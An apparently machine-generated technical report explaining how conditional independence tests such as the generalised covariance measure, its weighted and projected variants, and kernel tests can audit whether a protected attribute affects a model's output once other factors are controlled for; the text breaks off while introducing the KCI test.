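# Conditional independence tests as fairness audits: does a protected attribute affect a model's output once latent features are controlled for?

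## What does it mean for a protected attribute to matter after other factors are held fixed?

A fairness audit checks whether an algorithm's outputs differ between groups of people. Audits of models that score loan applicants, rank job candidates, flag defendants as high risk or read medical images often find differences by sex, race or age, but these differences alone do not show their cause. A hiring model may favour men because it responds to sex, or because it responds to experience and the men who applied have more of it. A conditional independence test is a statistical way to examine this. It compares the model's outputs for people who differ in the attribute but are alike in the other factors, and checks whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

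Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that someone auditing an opaque ranking typically has the input features, the protected attributes and the ranking, but not the model's scoring function. A ranking can correlate with gender merely because gender correlates with a legitimate feature such as education. It can also look balanced on average even though people from the protected group regularly rank below others with identical task-relevant features. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using overall selection rates.

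The rest of this report uses four symbols. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not affect a decision without justification. The model output, Ŷ, is the score, class or ranking that the audited model produces. The controls, Z, are the variables the auditor holds fixed when examining how Ŷ relates to A. A latent factor, U, is a quantity, such as skill or disease severity, that the auditor would like to hold fixed but that nobody observes directly.

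### A hiring example

Suppose a model selects job candidates from two groups, and suppose for now that the auditor can see which candidates are highly skilled.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are highly skilled | 80% | 40% |
| Selection rate among the highly skilled | 70% | 70% |
| Selection rate among the rest | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate overall | 60% | 40% |

The bottom row follows from the others: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 for group 1, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40 for group 0. Equally skilled candidates are selected at the same rate in both groups. The overall 20-point gap is the product of the 40-point difference between the groups' shares of skilled people and the 50-point difference between the selection rates of skilled and other candidates (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it would be zero if either difference were zero.

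Output and attribute are independent, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A, when knowing a person's group adds no information about the output. For a yes-or-no decision this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0),

which fails here, since 60% is not 40%. They are conditionally independent given Z, in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Z, when the same holds at each value z of the controls:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Z = z).

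With skill as the control, this holds at both skill levels. The relation is also symmetric, so once a candidate's skill is known, whether the model selected them gives no information about their group. For example, if the two groups are equally large, two thirds of the skilled candidates belong to group 1, and so do two thirds of the skilled candidates the model selects.

When the output is a score rather than a decision, independence requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups at each skill level, not just the average. If both groups average 50 points at a given skill level but one group's scores spread more widely, a cut-off at 70 will let through a larger share of that group.

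A small change to the table produces the opposite pattern. If group 1 stays the same but the model selects 90% of the skilled candidates and 40% of the rest in group 0, the overall rate in group 0 becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, the same as in group 1. Yet at either skill level, a candidate from group 0 has a 20-point advantage. So neither kind of independence implies the other, and an auditor who checks only the overall rates can miss a gap between equally skilled candidates or infer one that doesn't exist.

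The standard real example is graduate admission at Berkeley, which statisticians analysed in 1975. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but the pattern changed once the analysts accounted for the departments to which people had applied. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a measure of the conditional gap, which is the absolute difference in selection rates at each value of the controls, averaged over those values. On the original hiring table this measure is 0 and the overall gap is 20 points, while on the altered table the two figures are reversed. Without the absolute value, an advantage at one skill level could cancel a disadvantage at another.

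### Fairness criteria as independence statements

Several of the best-known definitions of fairness are statements of this form and differ only in what they put in the place of Z.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model's output to be independent of the protected attribute, with no controls (Ŷ ⊥ A). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it. An employer can satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. The related "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares selection rates as a ratio. The model in the hiring table fails this rule because 40/60 is about 0.67, below the threshold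 of 0.8.

Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalised odds, which controls for the true label Y: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. The true label is the actual outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower defaults. For a yes-or-no decision, equalised odds means that the two groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If "highly skilled" is the true label in the hiring example, the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalised odds even though it violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

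*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines conditional statistical parity as equal rates after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" factors. The definition leaves the choice of factors open. In the paper's pretrial detention example, courts meet the criterion if they detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions equally often. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) treats this criterion and plain statistical parity as the two core metrics for its legal analysis.

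Xu and colleagues show that their conditional criterion becomes demographic parity when the set of controls is empty, and equalised odds when the control is the true label. A fourth criterion, sufficiency, swaps the roles of Y and Ŷ in equalised odds. It requires Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, so that people with the same output have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group. The hiring model violates sufficiency. Of the candidates it selects, 93% (0.56/0.60) are highly skilled in group 1, against 70% (0.28/0.40) in group 0. This reflects a general result that, as Ferrara recounts, two teams proved independently. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no model can satisfy both equalised odds and sufficiency, except in highly restrictive cases.

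Conditional statistical parity depends on which features count as "legitimate". Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that it is hard to find legitimate features that do not correlate at least partly with race, and that the criterion need not reduce disparities (the hiring table, with its 60% and 40%, passes). An employer who wants to keep a group out can also demand more schooling than the job needs, knowing that the group has less of it. An auditor who then controls for schooling will find no gap. The criterion can be computed for any Z, so the choice of Z needs a justification from outside the mathematics.

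### How the attribute reaches the model

This kind of audit needs A, Ŷ and Z for each person, wherever A comes from. But A's source affects what the auditor might be examining, and there are three cases to distinguish.

The protected attribute may be an explicit input to the model. COMPAS, a tool that gives US defendants risk scores from 1 to 10, uses more than 100 factors, including age and sex. Two defendants who differ only in age can therefore receive different scores.

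In other systems nobody enters the attribute, but a model can infer it from its other inputs, such as a photograph of a face or, less obviously, a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. (The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.) Radiologists had widely assumed this was nearly impossible. The team looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65.

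Models can also predict demographic attributes from tissue slides, though less uniformly. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. Averaged over organs, their models predicted sex best (AUROC 0.828), then age group (0.733), then self-reported race (0.662). They predicted sex almost perfectly from stomach tissue (0.970) but only slightly better than chance from pancreas tissue (0.594). All such findings show where a diagnostic model could use the attribute, and so where it would make sense to test for that use. As Chen and colleagues caution, they do not show that the model uses it.

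Finally, the attribute may appear only in the auditor's records. Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule to decide which students to check for undue payments. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule used type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents received higher risk scores. The rule did not use migration background, which the auditors had to obtain from the national statistics office as aggregate figures. They compared overall high-risk rates, a check of demographic parity, and found that students with a non-European migration background had been rated high-risk more often. This had gone unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced EUR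 61 million in compensation.

Even when a protected attribute appears only in the auditor's file, a model may be able to infer it to some degree from its inputs. Three coarse variables cannot identify a student's background as reliably as an X-ray can identify a patient's sex, but they correlate with it, and enough weak correlates together allow a good guess. Hardt and colleagues call such substitutes "redundant encodings". Because of them, deleting the attribute from the inputs gives little assurance that it has no effect on the output.

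### What the auditor holds fixed

Recorded variables, such as prior convictions, years of schooling or the department a student applied to, are the simplest controls. People may disagree about whether these variables justify different outcomes, but it is clear what it means to compare people who have the same values for them.

Auditors often want to hold fixed a factor that their data don't record directly. The hiring table conditions on skill, but real data files contain test scores, grades and references instead, each of which measures skill with error. Skill is a latent factor, U, as are disease severity and creditworthiness. An observed variable that stands in for a latent factor is a proxy, and holding a proxy fixed is not the same as holding the factor fixed. If the hiring table used an imperfect measure of skill, it would show a gap even though the model treats equally skilled people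 alike.

Another candidate is a neural network's representation of the input (also known as its features or embedding), a long vector of numbers from which the network computes its output. An auditor with thousands of chest X-rays but no severity scores might hold the representation fixed as a stand-in for severity.

Labour economics provides a precedent, with wages in place of a model's output. Economists who study the gender pay gap compare men and women with similar careers, and have usually summarised each career in a few hand-made variables. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) instead uses representations from CAREER, a model of job histories, and finds that they account for more of the gap. These representations capture, among other things, parts of the job history that correlate with both wage and gender and that the usual variables omit.

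A representation can, however, contain information about the protected attribute, so holding the representation fixed also holds some of that attribute fixed. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that simple linear classifiers could decode demographic information from the representations of chest X-ray models. When the researchers erased most of this information, age groups differed less in how often a diagnostic model called sick patients healthy.

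### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarm and power

The percentages in the hiring table describe a whole population, but an auditor sees only a sample, which can show a gap even when the population has none. If the true selection rate among skilled candidates is 70% in both groups and the auditor observes 20 skilled candidates from each, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of about 14 points. With 2,000 from each group, it is about 1.4 points. For this reason, Ferrara argues against the habit of comparing a single disparity figure with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

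A hypothesis test takes sample size into account. Its null hypothesis here is that Ŷ ⊥ A | Z. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the hiring example, the auditor can obtain it by repeatedly shuffling the group labels at random among the skilled candidates, doing the same among the rest, and recomputing the gap. This preserves the link between group and skill but breaks any other link between group and output. If 2 of 99 reshuffled datasets show a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) tests equalised odds in a similar way, with weighted shuffles that preserve the relation between the attribute and the true label.

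The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level α chosen in advance, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, or type I error, and a valid test limits the probability of this error to at most α. Power is the probability that the test detects a dependence that exists, and it grows with the size of the dependence and the size of the sample. In the altered table, for example, the model selects 90% of skilled candidates in group 0 and 70% in group 1. An ordinary comparison of the two rates at α = 0.05 detects this difference in roughly one sample out of three with 20 skilled candidates from each group, and in almost every sample with 200 from each.

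Shuffling within skill levels is easy because there are only two levels. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, point out that with a few discrete control values and enough data, the problem is essentially ordinary independence testing. With a continuous control, or a representation of several hundred numbers, hardly any two people share a value, so the auditor has to use data from people whose values are only close.

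## Why is conditional independence hard to test, and how does the generalised covariance measure do it?

Comparing people whose control values are close makes sense only if outputs and group shares change gradually as the controls change. If either could jump between two almost identical values of Z, a person's nearest neighbours would be a poor guide to the output or group share expected at that person's own value. The data alone cannot rule out such jumps, because a finite sample leaves gaps between the values it contains, and this limits what any test of conditional independence can achieve.

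### The impossibility theorem

Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, with continuous controls, no test can limit false alarms for every distribution and still detect dependence more often than chance. If a test's false alarm rate is at most α for every distribution in which Ŷ ⊥ A | Z holds, its power is at most α against every distribution in which Ŷ ⊥ A | Z fails. With α = 0.05, an auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

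The theorem holds at every sample size. Only the controls have to be continuous, so it also covers a yes-or-no decision and an attribute with two values. In practice, it means that if a test detects some particular dependence with probability 80%, there are distributions with no conditional dependence for which it raises a false alarm with probability as close to 80% as one likes, or higher. Ordinary independence testing doesn't have this problem, because shuffling one variable always shows what chance alone would produce.

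He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example that makes the theorem easier to believe. The control Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and D is the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. The attribute is D plus random noise, and the output is D plus separate random noise. Anyone who knows Z exactly also knows D, so only the two unrelated noise terms remain unknown, and the output and attribute are conditionally independent given Z.

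But nobody could discover this from the data. The correlation between attribute and output is about 0.89 (the digit has a variance of 8.25 and each noise term a variance of 1), while Z looks unrelated to both. Ordinary software stores about 16 significant digits, so the file would not contain the thirtieth. A test that can detect a real dependence of this strength will also give a false positive here.

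In their proof, Shah and Peters apply this trick to any distribution in which output and attribute are conditionally dependent. They write the control as a string of binary digits, cut it off at a late position and append the digits of the rounded attribute. The new control differs from the old one by as little as they like, but it contains the attribute. Once the control is known, the attribute therefore adds no information about the output, so conditional independence holds. Samples from the two distributions are nearly the same, so a test that often rejects under the original distribution will also often reject under the new one. Most of the technical work deals with tests whose rejection rules are so intricate that tiny changes to the data could alter the result.

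Real credit scores don't encode the applicant's sex in their thirtieth decimal place, and He and colleagues doubt that this adversarial construction explains why the tests fail so often in practice. Shah and Peters simulated a milder, more realistic version of the problem, in which the attribute and the output each equal the same wavy function of the control plus independent noise. A regression can learn and remove a slow wave, but it can't learn a fast one from few observations, and the part of the wave that remains looks like dependence. At each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found a wave fast enough to push their own test's false alarm rate above its nominal 5%.

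### What escapes the theorem

This problem doesn't arise when a control has only a few values, because the auditor can shuffle group labels within each value, as in the hiring example. The auditor can also round a continuous control into a few bands and shuffle within those, but the test then controls only for the band. People within a band still differ in the original control, and if the groups differ in it too, a gap can remain that has nothing to do with the attribute.

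The other exception is when the distribution of A given Z is known, which statisticians call the "model-X" setting (X is their usual symbol for the variable under test). The auditor draws a new attribute value for each person from the distribution at that person's Z, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. Comparing the original statistic with the recomputed ones gives a valid p-value, just as with shuffled labels, even if the auditor doesn't know how the output depends on Z.

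An auditor who assigns the attribute, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a fictitious CV carries a man's or a woman's name, knows the attribute's distribution. With records of real people, the auditor has to estimate it. Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023) point out in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* that tests relying on such an estimate may raise too many false alarms, even in very large samples, if the estimate does not converge to the truth.

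Any useful test with continuous controls has to assume something that rules out part of the null hypothesis. Shah and Peters argue that analysts should be able to judge whether that assumption holds. Many people can tell whether a regression predicts well, but few can tell whether the joint distribution of a score, an attribute and forty controls has the right form. Shah and Peters therefore propose a test whose validity depends almost entirely on how well its regressions predict.

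### The generalised covariance measure, step by step

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) checks whether the model's output and the protected attribute still vary together after subtracting what the controls predict of each. It has four steps.

1. Predict the attribute from the controls. Call the prediction for person i ê(Zᵢ). If the attribute has two values, coded 0 and 1, this is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group 1.
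2. Predict the model's output from the controls, without using the attribute. Call this prediction m̂(Zᵢ).
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value to get two residuals, and multiply them: Rᵢ = (Aᵢ − ê(Zᵢ)) × (Ŷᵢ − m̂(Zᵢ)).
4. Divide the mean of these products by its standard error.

In symbols, with R̄ for the mean of the n products and s for their standard deviation, the test statistic is

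T = R̄ / (s/√n) = √n × R̄ / s.

Based on the controls, a candidate has a predicted 70% chance of being in group 1 and a predicted score of 0.50. If the candidate is in group 1 and scores 0.60, the residuals (actual minus predicted values) are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and their product is 0.03. A candidate with the same controls who is in group 0 and scores 0.45 has residuals of −0.7 and −0.05, and their product is 0.035. Both products are positive because the group 1 candidate scored higher than predicted and the group 0 candidate scored lower. If group membership has no bearing on the score once the controls are fixed, positive and negative products balance on average.

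If the null hypothesis is true and the conditions below hold, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis at α = 0.05 when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose an audit of 2,000 people gives products with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√2000 ≈ 0.0045, so T ≈ 2.24. The two-sided p-value is about 0.025, so the auditor would reject conditional independence.

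Any regression method can supply the predictions. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that this choice determines what the test effectively assumes. With linear regressions, the GCM is close to the classical partial correlation test. With random forests or boosted trees, it can also remove curved relationships. For an attribute with several categories, such as race, the auditor can compute one T per category and use the largest absolute value. Shah and Peters show how to find the threshold for that maximum by simulation, accounting for the correlation between the statistics.

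The generalised covariance measure checks only whether the residuals are correlated. A test of full independence between them would detect more, but it can raise a false alarm when the attribute and output are conditionally independent. Shah and Peters give a small example in which the attribute and output each equal Z times their own independent standard normal noise. The two are conditionally independent given Z, but both residuals tend to be large when Z is far from zero and small when it is near zero, so the size of one predicts the size of the other. The residuals are therefore dependent, even though the products of the residuals still average zero.

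The same example shows why the GCM divides by the standard deviation of the residuals' products. The classical partial correlation test instead multiplies the two residuals' standard deviations, which gives 1 here, but the standard deviation of their products is √3. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √3, and a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time in large samples.

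### How good the two predictions must be

Because the predictions ê and m̂ are never perfect, each residual is the sum of true noise, which the controls could not have predicted, and a prediction error. The product of the two residuals therefore has four terms. The first is the product of the two noises, which averages to zero under the null hypothesis and produces the normal distribution of T. The next two multiply the noise in one variable by the prediction error in the other, and they largely average out as long as the prediction errors shrink. The last is the product of the two prediction errors, which need not average out. If the regressions overestimate both attribute and output for some people and underestimate both for others, this term is positive and looks like a real effect.

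The main condition is therefore that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, but one can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. In the earlier audit of 2,000 people, if both predictions are typically off by 0.1, and always in the same direction, the product of their errors averages 0.010 and accounts for the entire result. If they are off by 0.03, the product averages 0.0009 and shifts T by only 0.2.

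This requirement is modest with one control but becomes severe as the number of controls grows. Shah and Peters note that, without further structure, at least one of the two regression functions has to be smooth. By their inequality, it needs roughly half as many derivatives as there are controls. That means five derivatives for ten controls and 256 for a representation of 512 numbers, which nobody can check. Other kinds of structure can replace smoothness. For example, if only a few controls matter and their effects are linear, the lasso (a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero) can predict well enough even with many controls.

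The product of the two true residuals must also have a finite variance greater than zero. The variance is zero if the controls exactly determine either the attribute or the output. They determine the output when the auditor controls for the features from which the model computes its score. When the variance is zero, T's numerator and denominator contain only prediction error, and the normal distribution no longer applies.

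When the conditions hold uniformly across a class of distributions, a single sample size is large enough to bring the false alarm rate close to α for all of them. Under weaker guarantees, the rate approaches α for each distribution as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may vary widely between distributions. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, count the stronger guarantee as an advantage of the GCM over most other tests.

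Their simulations also show how easily the conditions fail at realistic sample sizes. They used seven controls, 500 to 2,000 observations, and random forests for the GCM's regressions. The GCM and the two extensions described below all rejected a true null hypothesis significantly too often in several scenarios or sample sizes. In the hardest scenario, the attribute and the output followed the same sine wave in one of the controls, and most of the tests still rejected the true null hypothesis with 2,000 observations. Bergen and colleagues' own test, a kernel version of the GCM with a different kind of random forest, stayed close to the nominal false alarm rate in the other three scenarios and approached it in this one.

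### When the regressions are wrong

More data does not help if a regression converges to the wrong function. Maia Polo and colleagues worked out what happens to the GCM in this case. Let δ_A(Z) and δ_Y(Z) be the errors that remain in the two predictions however much training data there is. In large samples, T then centres on

√n × (average conditional covariance + average of δ_A(Z) × δ_Y(Z)) / σ,

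where σ is the standard deviation of the residual products. The conditional covariance is the covariance between output and attribute among people with the same controls, and under the null hypothesis it is zero. What is left is the average product of the two errors.

If either regression is right in the limit, the average product of their errors is zero and the false alarm rate is correct, a property known as double robustness. If both are wrong in related ways, the false alarm rate climbs towards 100% as the sample grows. With σ = 0.20 and an average error product of 0.005, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 9% of the time with 500 people, 20% with 2,000 and 71% with 10,000. An average error product of −0.005 would instead hide a real conditional covariance of 0.005 at any sample size.

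The errors are correlated in this way when both regressions miss the same feature of the controls. In one of Maia Polo and colleagues' simulations, the outcome and the variable standing in for the attribute both depended on the square of a combination of the controls, but every regression was linear. The more strongly the outcome depended on the squared term, the more often the GCM falsely rejected conditional independence.

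Choosing the right type of model does not guarantee a valid test either. Another simulation had 500 controls and 250 training observations, and both true relationships were linear, with five controls relevant to each variable. The lasso limited false alarms fairly well, but the minimum-norm solution, a linear fit that spreads its weight over all the controls, produced an invalid test for most of the 100 training sets. An auditor who controls for a neural representation can easily have a similar ratio of controls to observations.

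Maia Polo and colleagues propose a different test, the Rao-Blackwellized predictor test (RBPT), that tolerates some of these errors. For a two-valued attribute it works as follows. The auditor trains a predictor g(A, Z) of the output that uses both attribute and controls. The auditor then removes the attribute by averaging over it,

h(Z) = e(Z) × g(1, Z) + (1 − e(Z)) × g(0, Z),

where e(Z) is the probability of belonging to group 1 given the controls. On separate test data, the auditor compares the two predictors' errors and rejects conditional independence if g is significantly more accurate than h.

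If the attribute is irrelevant given the controls, any use that g makes of it is noise. Averaging this noise away can only improve the predictions, provided the measure of error is convex, as squared error is. So under the null hypothesis h tends to predict better than g, and the test can tolerate some error in the estimate of e(Z). The predictor g can be badly wrong without causing false alarms, but it must be reasonably good for the test to have power, and the better it is, the less error the test can tolerate. In the simulations the RBPT was somewhat conservative. A variant replaces the averaging step with a second regression that predicts g(A, Z) from Z, which is useful when e(Z) is hard to estimate.

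The researchers also tried the tests on car insurance prices from a ProPublica investigation in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Each ZIP code has a price for the same hypothetical customer, a measure of driving risk (the control) and a label for whether it is a minority area (the attribute). To create data in which the null hypothesis is known to hold, they rounded driving risk to twenty values and shuffled prices among ZIP codes with the same rounded value. At a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, the RBPT and its variant controlled false alarms better than the other tests, including the GCM. Auditors can use this method to check whether a test is trustworthy on their own data, although the check only covers the rounded version of the controls. On the real prices, all the tests gave the strongest evidence of discrimination in Illinois, followed by Texas, Missouri and California.

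### What the GCM measures when there are two groups

With accurate regressions, the mean product R̄ estimates the conditional covariance between output and attribute, averaged over the controls. This has a simple form when the attribute has two values. Let m₁(z) and m₀(z) be the average outputs in groups 1 and 0 among people with controls z, and let gap(z) = m₁(z) − m₀(z).

At a given z, a share e(z) of people belong to group 1 and have an attribute residual of 1 − e(z). The remaining share, 1 − e(z), belong to group 0 and have an attribute residual of −e(z). The average product of attribute residual and output is therefore

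e(z) × (1 − e(z)) × m₁(z) − (1 − e(z)) × e(z) × m₀(z) = e(z)(1 − e(z)) × gap(z).

Subtracting the predicted output changes nothing, because the attribute residual averages zero at each z. So the GCM targets the average of e(Z)(1 − e(Z)) × gap(Z). When the output is also a yes-or-no decision, this agrees with a formula for the conditional covariance. *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) gives it as the probability that both variables equal 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities of equalling 1.

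The altered hiring table from the previous section, where the gap is −20 points at both skill levels, shows the formula at work. With equally large groups, 60% of candidates are skilled and e is 2/3 among them, while among the rest e is 1/4. The GCM's target is

−0.20 × (0.6 × 2/9 + 0.4 × 3/16) ≈ −0.042.

The products have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so 100 candidates would give a T of around −2.3. On the original table, where equally skilled candidates have equal chances, the target is zero.

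The factor e(1 − e) is largest, at 0.25, where the two groups are equally common. It falls to about 0.01 where 99% of people belong to one group, and to zero where the controls reveal the group completely. A 20-point gap at e = 0.99 adds only 0.002 to the average. The GCM therefore gives most weight to people who can be compared with similar members of the other group. If such people are rare, the test has little power, however large the gap. Such data lack overlap, which requires each group to occur with non-negligible probability at every value of the controls.

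R̄ is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing it by the average of e(1 − e), which the mean squared attribute residual estimates, gives a weighted average gap. In the hiring case this is −0.042/0.208 = −0.20, the 20 points in the table. In the audit of 2,000 people, a mean product of 0.010 would correspond to a gap of 5 points if the average of e(1 − e) were 0.20. An auditor should report the gap alongside T, because with enough people even a trivial gap produces a large T.

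### Gaps that cancel

The GCM averages signed gaps, so opposite gaps can cancel. For example, gaps of equal size and opposite sign cancel when people fall into two equally large strata, such as younger and older applicants, with equally many members of each group in both.

| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate, group 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | +10 points | −10 points |
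| e(1 − e) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| e(1 − e) × gap | +0.025 | −0.025 |

The average of the last row is zero, so the GCM will reject no more often than it would for a model that ignores the group, however large the sample. Yet group membership affects every applicant's chances. If group 1 made up only 20% of stratum 2, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.16 and the average would be +0.0045. A large enough audit would then show an advantage for group 1, even though group 1 is at a disadvantage in stratum 2, which contains half the applicants.

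He et al. illustrate the same problem with a continuous control. In their simulation, the correlation between the residuals follows a sine curve as the control changes, so it is clearly positive in some regions, clearly negative in others and zero on average. They also show that the GCM is nearly a special case of the kernel tests described in the next section.

Bergen and colleagues distinguish the GCM's averaging over the controls from a second limitation, which is that it considers only linear functions of output and attribute. It therefore misses a difference in the spread of scores if the averages match. Yes-or-no decisions don't have this second problem, because the selection rate describes the whole distribution.

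### Weighted and projected versions

The weighted GCM of Scheidegger and colleagues multiplies each residual product by a weight that depends on the controls, w(Zᵢ), before averaging. In the table above, a weight of +1 in stratum 1 and −1 in stratum 2 makes both contributions positive, and the average becomes 0.025. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (2025) states that the GCM's null hypothesis requires the conditional covariance to be zero only on average, while the weighted version's null hypothesis requires it to be zero at almost every value of the controls.

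An auditor doesn't know the right weights in advance. One variant of the test tries several fixed weight functions and combines the results. The other uses one part of the data to estimate where the conditional covariance is positive and where it is negative, then computes the test statistic on the rest with weights of +1 and −1 accordingly. Without this split, the weights would make random fluctuations look like effects. Scheidegger and colleagues show that the second variant can detect every kind of conditional dependence when output and attribute are both categorical, given enough data and good enough regressions.

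Using part of the data to find the weights can reduce the test's power. Suppose the auditor of the two strata has 2,000 applicants, uses 30% of them to find the weights and gets the weights right. The remaining 1,400 give a T of around 3.8, where the ordinary GCM would give about zero. But if the gap were +10 points in both strata, the ordinary GCM would reach about 4.5 with all 2,000 applicants, and the weighted version would still reach only 3.8. In simulations with 200 observations, Scheidegger and colleagues also found that the ordinary GCM had more power when the dependence was close to linear but lost it rapidly as the dependence became curved, while the weighted tests kept much of theirs.

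Weights do not help when the conditional covariance is zero everywhere. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, give the example of an outcome that equals X² plus noise, where X is standard normal. In a fairness audit, X could be age measured from its average, with a model that favours the youngest and oldest applicants equally over those in between. The output falls with age below the average and rises with age above it, so the covariance is zero even though age affects the output.

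Their projected covariance measure (PCM) first estimates the form the dependence takes. The auditor uses one half of the data to predict the output from the attribute and controls together, then subtracts the part of this prediction that the controls alone can account for. This gives a new variable describing how the attribute seems to shift the output for each person. The auditor divides it by an estimate of the output's remaining variance, so noisy cases count for less. The auditor then runs the GCM on the other half of the data, with the new variable in the attribute's place. In the age example, the new variable is roughly X² − 1, which does covary with the output. Any dependence of this kind should make T positive, so the test is one-sided and rejects when T exceeds 1.645 at α = 0.05.

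With two groups, the first step estimates the shift (A − e(Z)) × gap(Z). Ignoring the division by the variance, the PCM therefore targets the average of e(Z)(1 − e(Z)) × gap(Z)², where gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel because they are squared. This average is 0.0025 in the two strata. Half of the 2,000 applicants are left for the test, so T would be around 3.2 if the first half had produced a good estimate.

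Different random splits of the same data may lead to different conclusions, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure over many splits and averaging the T values. In their simulations, they compare this average with the usual threshold of 1.645, an approach they expect to be conservative. A threshold about 25% higher guarantees control of the false alarm rate in large samples, even in pathological cases, but reduces power.

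The PCM tests whether the average output depends on the attribute once the controls are fixed. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as testing conditional independence, so in principle the PCM can detect any dependence. For a score, it cannot detect a difference in spread alone. An auditor who worries about a cut-off at the top of the scale needs a test that can detect differences there. *GFCM* (2026) adds other functions of the residuals to the GCM's plain product, including some that compare the output with its expected 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles given the controls. These can detect a difference in the tails even when the groups have the same mean and variance. The impossibility theorem still applies, and each choice of functions leaves some kinds of dependence undetected, so auditors have to choose functions that suit the disparity they want to detect.

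## How do kernel tests work, and why do they raise false alarms?

An auditor who uses the GCM or one of its extensions decides beforehand which functions of the output to examine, such as its average or 90th percentile. Kernel tests examine a very large family of functions at once, so they can detect kinds of dependence the auditor did not anticipate. The same sensitivity can cause false alarms, because small regression errors can look like dependence.

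### Kernels

A kernel is a function k(a, a′) that scores how similar two values are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. With ℓ = 0.1, model scores of 0.50 and 0.60 have a similarity of 0.61, while scores of 0.50 and 0.90 have a similarity of 0.0003.

Each kernel defines a family of functions. With one value fixed at 0.50, the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on 0.50. Sums of many such bumps, with different centres and positive or negative weights, can approximate almost any curve, such as one that is high at both ends of the score range and low in the middle. The linear kernel, k(a, a′) = a × a′, produces only straight lines. A kernel is universal if functions in its family can approximate every function with a finite mean square arbitrarily closely. The Gaussian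 kernel is universal, unlike the linear kernel.

A kernel also equals the inner product of two feature vectors, k(a, a′) = ⟨φ(a), φ(a′)⟩, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Each entry of φ(a) is a function of a. These vectors follow from the kernel's formula and are unrelated to a neural network's representation. For the Gaussian kernel, φ(a) is infinitely long, but the test never has to compute it because it needs only inner products, which the kernel gives directly.

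### KCI step by step

Kun Zhang and colleagues introduced the kernel conditional independence test (KCI) in 2011. It resembles the GCM but uses feature vectors instead of single numbers.

1. Replace each person's attribute and output with their feature vectors.
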